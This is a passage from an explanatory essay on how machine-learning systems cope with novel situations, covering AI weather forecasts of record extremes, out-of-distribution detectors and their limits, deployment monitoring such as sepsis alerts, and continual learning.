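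Similar examples in the training data aren't always enough, either. The five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this type between 2020 and 2023 brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts for them peaked between 30 and 60 mm, though it had trained on a storm with 126 mm. One reason is that AI models tend to blur small features. If a model predicts a sharp band of rain slightly out of place, training penalises it once where the rain was forecast and again where it fell, so a smooth forecast scores better. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai suggest the same cause. One day ahead, it predicted 44 mm, well above the old local maximum, although the event was as new to it then as it had been four days earlier.

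Sun and colleagues suggest that similar storms from distant parts of the world may lie close together in the model's internal representation. If so, Dubai's storm is like the magnesium compounds in the materials study, which were missing from the training data but fell in a region the data covered well.

### Testing models on broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested finished models on real record-breaking weather. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. For each point and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any later value beyond those limits as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345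 wind records. One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points and on several days, so these are not counts of separate events.

They compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, which was ECMWF's most detailed single forecast. Over all days of 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, although Pangu-Weather was less accurate on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made), especially the short ones. The AI models also predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling. The researchers found the same pattern in 2018 and concluded that the models have a systematic problem with extrapolation.

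### Why a perfect forecast can look too low

Three groups dispute that conclusion, partly because of how the test selects its days. Suppose that, given everything known on Monday, Wednesday's temperature has a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A model that must give a single number, and whose training penalises squared error, does best by forecasting the mean, 38 °C.

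Now consider only the days that turn out hotter than 42 °C, which is two standard deviations above the mean. About 2.3% of such forecasts precede a day that hot, and the average temperature on those days is

38 + 2 × φ(2)/(1 − Φ(2)) = 38 + 2 × 0.0540/0.02275 ≈ 42.7 °C.

φ(2) is the height of the standard normal curve at 2, and 1 − Φ(2) is the area under the curve beyond 2. On the selected days, the forecast looks about 4.7 degrees too low on average, though no better single forecast was possible under this measure of error. On the other days it is about 0.1 degrees too high on average, and the errors cancel over the whole set.

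The gap also grows as the threshold rises. On days above 44 °C, the average is 44.6 °C, so the same forecast looks 6.6 degrees too low. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result without assuming a normal distribution. Errors that grow with the size of the record are therefore not enough to show that a model has a ceiling.

This explains why the AI models would look too cool on record days, but not why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a simulation, so it is more like one random draw from the distribution than like its mean. If a draw contains no extra information about Wednesday, it also averages 38 on the days that exceed 42, and its individual errors are larger. To do better, HRES must have had better information, benefited from the data used to judge it or exaggerated extremes. A model that added 2 degrees to every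 forecast, for example, would be only 2.7 degrees too low on the selected days. Judging forecasts only on disasters rewards anyone who predicts disasters too often, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and checked for it. In one check, they counted false alarms as well as misses. In another, they looked only at cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one then occurred. HRES still performed better, so the selection argument alone is not enough to dismiss the result.

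### What the critics found

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, reanalysed the same four models' forecasts for 2020. They asked how much information a forecast contains, even if its numbers are consistently too low. A forecaster who knows that heat records often follow a prediction of 38 °C can still use that prediction to issue a warning. They converted each model's numbers into probabilities based on what had happened after similar forecasts, then scored the probabilities for record values on all days, including those without a record. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time they considered.

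This measures what a model could achieve after correction, and the correction used the same year's outcomes as the scoring. The researchers also ran a parallel study of records in 2022, in which all the models started from the same data. HRES contained the most information at short lead times in that study but did not stay consistently ahead of the AI models. The AI models' errors on extremes were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

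*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares *ensembles* rather than single-number forecasts. An ensemble is a set of slightly different simulations, and the share of them that pass a threshold is the forecast probability of passing it. The paper tests two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. It scores the probabilities by their average squared difference from the outcome (1 if a record was broken, 0 if not). For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than ECMWF's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

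Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every simulation in ECMWF's ensemble. The figure was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to between 9% and 16%, so many of its misses came from errors that a forecasting office could fix. Even with this correction, ECMWF's ensemble scored worse than the AI ensembles at forecasting the probabilities of records.

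These results depend on which data count as the truth. ERA5 is one estimate of past weather. Another is ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles did better than ECMWF's ensemble when judged against the operational analysis, but worse on the three-day probabilities of records when judged against ERA5. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles' three-day scores were 10% and 7% better than ECMWF's.

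Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. They set thresholds at the records from 1979 to 2021, then at more extreme values, measured in standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in each month's extreme at that place. Their score combines the probability of passing a threshold with how far beyond it the value goes. For forecasts two days ahead, evaluated against ERA5, the AI ensembles improved on ECMWF's ensemble by 18% to 34% at the old heat records and by 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond them. For cold, the improvement was 34% to 41% at the old records and 20% to 42% at the more extreme threshold.

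The largest heat figures need care because the temperature went that high in only 28 readings. Most of the improvement came from giving lower probabilities to extreme heat that did not occur. On those 28 readings, WeatherNext 2's errors were about 18% larger than those of ECMWF's ensemble, which had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. That excess may partly reflect differences between the two datasets. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it is different from predicting an extreme that does occur. The evidence for the latter is stronger for cold, because all four AI ensembles did better on the most extreme cold readings themselves.

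Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated Zhang's comparison of single forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of two-day forecasts for values that are records according to ERA5. The columns differ only in the data used to measure the errors.

| Model | Heat, judged by ERA5 | Heat, judged by ECMWF's analysis | Wind, judged by ERA5 | Wind, judged by ECMWF's analysis |
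|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES ranks worst when judged by ERA5 and best when judged by ECMWF's analysis. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison judged HRES by ECMWF's analysis and the AI models by ERA5, a common practice meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between the datasets. In the table, this gives HRES an error of 0.87 °C, against at least 1.42 °C for the AI models. When Zhang and colleagues used a single standard for operational versions of the models, they chose ECMWF's analysis, which also favours HRES here. The ranking for heat still reverses on days when both HRES and an AI model predicted a record, so the selection of days can't fully explain the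 reversal.

### The weaker results for wind

For wind, HRES has the smallest errors in the table by both standards, and it still does when ECMWF's analysis is used to define the records as well as to measure the errors. But when HRES and an AI model both predicted a wind record, the AI model's errors were smaller when measured against ERA5.

The AI ensembles do better than the single forecasts on wind, but less reliably than they do on temperature. Three of the four ensembles in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study beat ECMWF's ensemble by 16% to 19% on wind records two days ahead. The fourth, a small version of the GenCast model, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, at two standard deviations beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen still beat ECMWF's ensemble on the combined score.

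*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in forecasts of tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) predicted the locations of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble did. But both it and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed closer to the reference data.

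### What the critics do not refute

None of this undermines the storm-removal experiment. Its networks had the same design and faced the same 20 storms, so the selection of extreme storms affected all of them. Only the training data can explain why some predicted pressures below 970 hPa and others stopped near 980 hPa. None of the three replies retrained a model without extremes, and Wessel and colleagues state that their results "do not rule out limitations" in extrapolation.

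The records in these tests are also not necessarily without precedent in the training data. A March heat record at one grid point may be an ordinary temperature there in April, or in March a few hundred kilometres away. An AI model can forecast many such records by translocation, applying what it learned from other places or times of year. In Wessel and colleagues' test, some records may not even have exceeded the local extremes in the training data. They counted records against the years 1979 to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the public forecasts for 2022 had training data through 2021.

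*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 journal papers and concluded that physics-based models still generally do better on record-breaking events. Only a handful of the papers explicitly covered such events, and almost all of those tested single forecasts rather than ensembles. The review left out preprints, so it does not consider the newer ensemble results. Those results now favor AI ensembles for record heat and probably for record cold, while the evidence for wind is mixed. The most direct evidence on storms stronger than any similar storm in the training data worldwide is still the deletion experiment, in which the AI model failed.

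### Language models and unfamiliar problems

Researchers can't test language models this cleanly, because the training data are enormous and developers rarely publish them. Apart from news after the training date, it is hard to name a subject that is certainly missing. A new problem can also be similar to ones in the training data. Language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, which shows that a learned system can do more than repeat answers it has seen. But a new proof can combine familiar steps, so we can't tell from these proofs how far the models went beyond their training.

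Models can also fail on problems that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) is a set of elementary tasks, some with images, that a model passes only if it succeeds on repeated tries and on close variants of the same task. This is stricter than a single try, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets three tries in a row right only 91% of the time. The paper gives examples that are straightforward for people but that leading models from several developers fail.

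The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests unfamiliar situations more directly. Its puzzle games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In the designers' tests, people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to *Schema* (2026), the credit for a level depends on the square of the ratio of a person's moves to the model's, so a model that takes twice as many moves as a person earns a quarter of the credit.

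*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the 25 public games. The same model reached 85.1% inside a software framework that let it write code to model each game and store what it had learned, though the two tests allowed different amounts of computing. Some of the difficulty may come from the visual format rather than novelty. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of five of the games after researchers rewrote them as text, as closely as they could.

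The high scores may also overstate how well models handle new games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) also reports near-perfect results on the public games, but warns that the models were released after the games and may have been trained on them. Scores on the public games don't show how the same systems would do on the other 110 games, which the organisers have kept out of general release.

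## Can the system, or the people running it, notice that something new has happened?

Developers often can't find out in advance which false cue a model relies on, so a warning when an unfamiliar input arrives would be valuable. A *novelty detector*, or out-of-distribution detector, flags inputs unlike the training data. Most detectors are added to a finished model. They convert numbers the model already computes into a single novelty score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers rarely have examples of the novel inputs they fear, so they usually set the threshold using ordinary inputs, for instance so that 5% of them cause an alarm.

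### Four ways to score novelty

The simplest score is the model's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest percentage in the softmax output, the *maximum softmax probability*, and treated a low value as a sign of novelty. They warned that this percentage is misleading on its own. But to detect novelty, it only has to be lower on novel inputs than on ordinary ones. For example, the CIFAR-10 network described earlier was far too confident about house numbers, but less confident than it was about its own test pictures.

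Softmax depends only on the gaps between the class scores, not on their size. If a network gives two classes scores of 10 and 8, its confidence is 88%. If the scores are 2 and 0, its confidence is again 88%, although it has found much less evidence for either class. The *energy score* keeps this information. In its basic form it is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k),

where z_k is the score for class k. The energies here are −10.1 and −2.1, and the higher value counts as more novel. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, state that this makes energy a better signal than softmax confidence in many large-scale tests. But it can fail in the same way far from the training data. In the earlier example with scores x and −x, the energy is −1.1 at the edge of the training data and −5.0 far outside it, so the distant input looks more familiar.

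Other detectors measure distance in the model's internal representation. Developers run the training cases through the network and save the numbers from the layer just before the class scores. The nearest-neighbour method then measures how far a new input lies from the closest saved cases. The Mahalanobis method keeps only the mean μ_c of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how widely the training cases spread around those means. For an input with representation h, it calculates

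(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

for every class and takes the smallest result. The matrix gives more weight to directions in which the training cases vary little. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, with no correlation between the two. An input 2 units from the mean then scores (2/2)² = 1 if it lies in the first direction and (2/0.5)² = 16 if it lies in the second.

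Developers can also train several models on the same data and check whether they disagree. The average prediction isn't enough to show this, because it is 50–50 both when two models each give 50% to cat and 50% to dog and when one is certain of cat and the other is certain of dog. Engineers instead use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. They take the entropy of the average prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. The result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the two undecided models and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the two that disagree.

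### How well detectors work

The usual measure of a detector is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of novel inputs the detector catches against the share of ordinary inputs it flags, as its threshold for flagging changes. The area equals the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Benchmarks also report the *false-alarm rate at 95% detection*, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines as the share of ordinary inputs a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the novel ones.

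In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared detectors on several networks trained on ImageNet. The novel pictures resemble ImageNet classes in the "near" tests and are more obviously different in the "far" tests, which include close-ups of textures. The table gives AUROC, with the false-alarm rate at 95% detection in brackets. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, and ResNet-50 is an older type of network.

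| Detector | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 73.5% (81.9%) | 86.0% (51.7%) | 76.0% (65.7%) | 85.2% (51.5%) |
| Energy | 62.4% (93.2%) | 79.0% (85.4%) | 75.9% (68.6%) | 89.5% (38.4%) |
| Nearest neighbour | 73.9% (70.7%) | 90.7% (32.3%) | 68.6% (74.2%) | 90.3% (34.3%) |
| Mahalanobis | 79.0% (66.1%) | 92.7% (29.9%) | 55.4% (85.4%) | 74.1% (63.0%) |

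The Mahalanobis method is the best of the four on one network and the worst on the other, so a developer needs to test a detector on the model it will monitor before choosing it. All four have difficulty detecting near novelty. Shin and Kim propose also measuring how unusual an input is along 16 internal directions typical of the class the network has predicted. Adding this measure raised the near-novelty AUROC of all 18 detectors they tried, on all seven networks. Even with this measure, the Mahalanobis detector on ViT-B/16 flagged 63.8% of ordinary pictures when set to catch 95% of the near-novel ones.

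Results also depend heavily on the choice of novel pictures. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, 2026) found 655 pictures in ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, under the label "electric ray". These are hard cases, because human checkers had let them through when ImageNet was built. The researchers tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong recent network, and set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary pictures caused a false alarm. The best detector for each dataset missed 1.2% of pictures in a set of plants, 16.9% in a carefully cleaned general set called NINCO, and 65.0% of the 655 pictures. These figures overstate how well detectors would work in practice, because an engineer has to choose one before knowing which kind of novelty will turn up.

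Outside image recognition, detectors may hardly work at all. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict the properties of materials. Every detector that had no examples of novel materials to learn from had a median AUROC, across 264 settings, within one percentage point of guessing. These results are a good reason to doubt a common assumption in this field, noted in *SABRE* (2026), that a detector which does well on a benchmark will do equally well in use.

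### When novel inputs are rare

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel inputs but also flags 5% of ordinary ones. Among a million inputs, 100 are novel and 999,900 are ordinary. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is real.

In general, if π is the share of inputs that are novel, the share of alarms that are true is

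π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

For half of the alarms in this example to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0095%, or roughly one ordinary input in 10,500. The example also assumes a detection rate that is too high for some kinds of novelty. EVA02-L's best detectors exceed that rate on plants, but at a 5% false-alarm rate they catch only 35% of the 655 mislabelled ImageNet pictures. With novelty of that kind, the million inputs would yield 35 true alarms and the same 50,000 false ones.

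AUROC does not reflect this problem because it stays the same however rare the novel cases are, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives a similar example with detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, about 57% of one detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% for a combination of detectors whose false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

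*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports that software for spotting unusual events in surveillance video raised a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second, or about 89% of all frames. Even when the researchers calibrated the software on the dataset they tested it on, it raised about seven false alarms a second. A guard could not use such a system, yet developers routinely present AUROC values of 70% to 90% as evidence that one is ready. Many of the true alarms would not matter either, because the "anomalies" in these datasets include a bicycle on a walkway and a person running.

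Engineers can reduce the work of handling alarms by responding only after several in a row, or by reviewing alarms later instead of acting on each one. Neither approach helps much if the novel event lasts only seconds.

### The proof that detection is not learnable in general

Better engineering might lower the false-alarm rate, but there may be a more basic obstacle. The best possible novelty score is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an input among novel cases divided by its probability among ordinary ones. No other score gives a better trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. But nobody can calculate the numerator without knowing what the novel cases look like.

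In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that detecting novel cases is not learnable in general. They call detection *learnable* if some method, trained only on ordinary cases, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the data grow, whatever the novel cases turn out to be.

More training data can't show which rule is best for flagging novel inputs if the data contain only ordinary ones. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half of the inputs in use are novel. In the first case, the novel inputs lie between 20 and 30, so the best rule accepts everything up to 10 and makes no errors. In the second case, they lie between 5 and 10, mixed with ordinary ones. The best rule then flags everything above 5 and has an error rate of 25%, because it wrongly flags half of the ordinary inputs. The first rule would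 have an error rate of 50% in the second case, and the second rule would have one of 25% in the first. The training data are identical in both cases.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be unlearnable even when novel and ordinary inputs never overlap, no matter how much data the method uses. They also identified conditions that are enough to make it learnable. Suppose engineers know that novel inputs always lie more than 1 unit away from every possible ordinary input. They can accept everything within 1 unit of a training example and flag the rest. This rule never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the ordinary range.

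That rule is close to the nearest-neighbour detector, so the theory gives practical methods some support. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of their earlier work, also concludes that detection is learnable for images when the novel ones differ clearly from ordinary ones in both subject and style. This agrees with the gap between near and far novelty in the benchmarks. The theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of novelty. An engineer who relies on a detector is assuming that novel inputs will be well separated from ordinary ones, and ordinary data can't confirm that assumption.

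### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes all detectors built on classifiers. These detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label, or whether the classifier's internal representation of the input looks unusual, rather than whether the input comes from a different source.

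Training doesn't push a classifier to learn features that it doesn't need for its own classes. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Dogs share most of the features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so the classifier represented them internally much as it did cats. The Mahalanobis method, used to detect the dogs as unfamiliar, had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

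Confidence can be a poor guide to whether an input is new, because a model can be unsure about ordinary inputs and confident about new ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues tested whether confidence-based methods could tell these photographs from novel images, the methods had an AUROC of only about 60%. In another test, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right on 96.3% of ordinary cases. With thresholds that let 95% of ordinary cases pass, confidence-based methods failed to flag more than 92% of the cases from two other collections of sentence pairs.

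Li and colleagues tested how much information the representation contains by training a separate classifier on both ordinary examples and novel ones, which a real detector never has. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points of AUROC short of a perfect score on a difficult test, and no detector using those features could remove that error. Most of the remaining error in real detectors came from not knowing which features to use. When the researchers kept only the features that best distinguished a given set of novel images, the Mahalanobis method improved by more than 10 points on average, but those features worked less well on other sets.

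Two obvious remedies had limited success. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers helped on most tests with new classes, but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for new objects that resembled the examples used to train it. For instance, a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, trained with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", could recognise bottles and cans as belonging to that class, but not hamsters and mice.

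Li and colleagues doubt that disagreement between models can reveal novel inputs, because unlimited data would remove all uncertainty about a model's weights, yet novel inputs would still exist. This part of the argument is weaker because it assumes that more data of the same kind would determine what the model does on every input. In the earlier epidemic example, even perfect early case counts would not determine the height of the peak.

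The strongest evidence for their diagnosis comes from a different kind of model, which compares a picture with written labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave such models a list of things outside ImageNet's classes. When GPT wrote the list using plausible near neighbours, the best model missed about 51% of the 655 difficult pictures. When the list contained the correct names of the novel objects, the model missed 6.0%. It could tell the objects apart, but only when someone had already supplied their names.

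Detectors can still be useful when they measure the wrong thing, because that measure can be a good proxy, as the far-novelty results show. Operators also often care less about where an input came from than about whether the model will get it wrong. In Guérin and colleagues' experiment, an alarm on every double-brightness image would mostly have interrupted the model when it was right.

### Watching the whole stream

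Operators who can't reliably judge a single input can still check whether a batch of recent inputs has changed in a way that worsens the model's performance. Comparing predictions with outcomes would show this directly, but outcomes may arrive late or never. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that works without outcomes and doesn't need the original training data once the model is in use.

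It has three steps.

1. Developers train the network so that its last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. They can then draw many alternative sets of answers, all of them compatible with the training.
2. They take a batch of ordinary cases that were not used in training and draw, say, 100 alternative sets of answers. For each set, they count how often it differs from the model's usual answers, and they keep the highest rate. Repeating this for many batches shows how high the figure normally goes.
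3. In use, they calculate the same figure for each batch of new cases. If it is higher than in 90% of the ordinary batches, the monitor raises an alert.

Disagreement tends to grow on inputs where the training data do not determine the answer, which are also where the model is likely to be wrong. A change that leaves the model's answers well determined should not trigger an alert. The method is therefore related to the divergence d in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

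Nguyen and colleagues tested it on changes known to reduce accuracy, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. On tissue images from a different hospital, it detected the change in 89% of trials with batches of 10 images and 99% with batches of 50. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of new pictures collected to imitate CIFAR-10, the figures were 40% and 74%. On heart-disease records from different hospitals, they were 38% and 69%, and results varied widely between repeated runs. A rival method, Detectron, did better in most of these tests, but it must retrain models during monitoring and keep access to the training data, which privacy rules may forbid.

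The most realistic test used hospital records and a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. When the researchers trained the model on data from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year, it lost little accuracy, and the monitor D3M raised few alerts. When they trained it only on adults aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients of other ages, its accuracy fell clearly as the share of those patients grew, and D3M and the other monitors detected the change.

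D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the change. Any method that works without labels needs some such assumptions, as the example of cats and dogs swapping names showed. Monitoring also takes time to collect a batch, so it would not have helped the first Waymo car in Phoenix. An operator who checks one batch a day at a 10% false-alarm rate should expect about 36 false alerts a year even if nothing changes.

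### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 changed hospitals' patient populations faster than any developer had planned for, and in one well-documented case people noticed before any novelty detector did. Many American hospitals used software from the records company Epic Systems to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the software's alerts before and after the disease arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43%, while the number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Alerts per patient therefore rose by a factor of about 2.2 (1.43/0.65).

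The study counted alerts but did not measure how many were wrong. Patients were sicker on average, and severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis, so some of the increase was probably justified. Staff still had to answer more than twice as many alerts per patient while dealing with the pandemic.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that in April 2020, the committee overseeing clinical AI at the University of Michigan Hospital switched off the sepsis alerts because so many were spurious. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, and the pandemic weakened that link. This was partly concept shift, since the same readings now called for a different answer. A novelty detector might well have missed it, because feverish patients who are short of breath were already common in hospital records. The staff knew there was a pandemic, which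 the model's inputs did not record.

Hospitals check their predictive models unevenly. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated the models' accuracy on data from their own health system. Some may have done so only once, so the share that would notice a sudden change through routine measurement is probably lower.

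### From an alarm to the right response

Noticing a change is of little use without a suitable response, so Hodge and colleagues treat detection and response as separate parts of a safe design. They call for both a monitor and an *update strategy* that sets out what to do immediately after an alert, how to judge its impact and how to correct the problem.

A hospital may have time for a committee to review the alerts periodically and then order a closer audit, retrain the model or test a replacement in the background, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest. The choice can still be difficult. When the Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alerts, it spared its staff the false alarms but also lost any correct warnings the software would have produced.

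A driverless car has only seconds to respond to something new. It can slow down, stop or ask a person for help, but each of these can be the wrong choice in some places. The failure may come after detection, as when one Waymo robotaxi detected flood water on the road and drove on. The response also has to suit the detector's error rate. In the base-rate example, a car that stopped at every alarm would make about 50,000 needless stops to catch 95 real events.

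## Why does a deployed system not learn from the surprise by itself?

A driver who misjudges a badly towed truck will probably watch the next one more closely, but in Phoenix a second Waymo car hit the same pickup minutes after the first. Most AI systems, as makers deploy them today, cannot adapt on their own. Learning from a surprise is technically hard, and makers also forbid it because nobody has tested the model that would result. Language models are a partial exception, since they can use new information without changing their weights.

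### What one surprise can teach

A network's weights change only during training, which compares each prediction with the right answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights accordingly. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) notes that in almost all applications developers stop training before release, and describes the weights of a released language model as "frozen".

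Leaving the training procedure running would not be enough, because it needs the right answer, and a system in use seldom receives one. A traffic predictor gets more feedback than most systems, since two seconds later the cameras show where the truck went, but they don't show what the car should have done. A sepsis model may never get a clear answer, because if doctors treat a patient after an alert and the patient stays well, either the alert was false or the treatment worked.

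One new example has little influence on a model, even if it comes with the right answer. Training reduces the average error over all cases, so a case added to a million others gets about a millionth of the weight. Even if the model's error on that case is a thousand times the average, it contributes only about 0.1% of the total error. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a child who touches a hot stove once and doesn't do it again.

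Engineers could count the new case thousands of times in training, but many rules fit a single case. From one collision, a model might learn to be careful around tow trucks, around vehicles at an angle or on that street in Phoenix. Another approach is to store memorable events separately and look them up when something similar happens. According to Lehman and colleagues, this is still uncommon in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward), and designers usually have to decide what the system stores and when it recalls it.

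### Forgetting the old cases

Giving the new case more influence can instead make the model get old cases wrong. Suppose a model has two weights and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned one case, the input (1, 1) with the right answer 2, by setting both weights to 1. The new case is the input (1, 0) with the right answer 3, but the model predicts 1. Because x₂ is 0, changing w₂ wouldn't affect the prediction, so training changes only w₁, raising it to 3. The model now gets the new case right but predicts 4 for the old one instead of 2.

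Training on both cases together would find weights of 3 and −1, which get both right, but training on the new case alone never does. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020) explains that each update moves the weights towards a solution for whatever data the network is receiving at the time, and so overwrites what it learned before, which engineers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

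The simplest fix is to keep the old data. Dohare and colleagues report that when developers have substantial new data, they most often discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on all the data, old and new. Each retraining can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Retraining also requires a data centre and a store of past cases, both too large to fit in a car.

*Continual learning* is the attempt to add new cases to a model without retraining it from scratch, and recent methods have reduced forgetting a good deal. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. When they updated all the weights, its score fell by 89%. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, it fell by 71%. When they updated only the memory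 entries that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text, it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual-learning methods on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The factory's machines generate too much data for the factory to store it all and retrain repeatedly, and a model updated only on the newest configuration may perform worse on older ones still in production. The continual-learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

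This is a large saving, but a new product configuration is a planned event that comes with its own data. Neither study shows a system learning the right lesson from a single unexpected event.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues call this *loss of plasticity*. To measure it separately from forgetting, they made each task a choice between two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as telling cats from houses, which gives about half a million possible tasks. The network trained on 1,200 pictures for one task, was tested on 200 others, and then moved on to the next pair. The tasks did not become harder on average, and the researchers never tested the network on earlier tasks, so forgetting could not lower its score.

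On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of test pictures right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Accuracy fell this way across many network designs and training settings.

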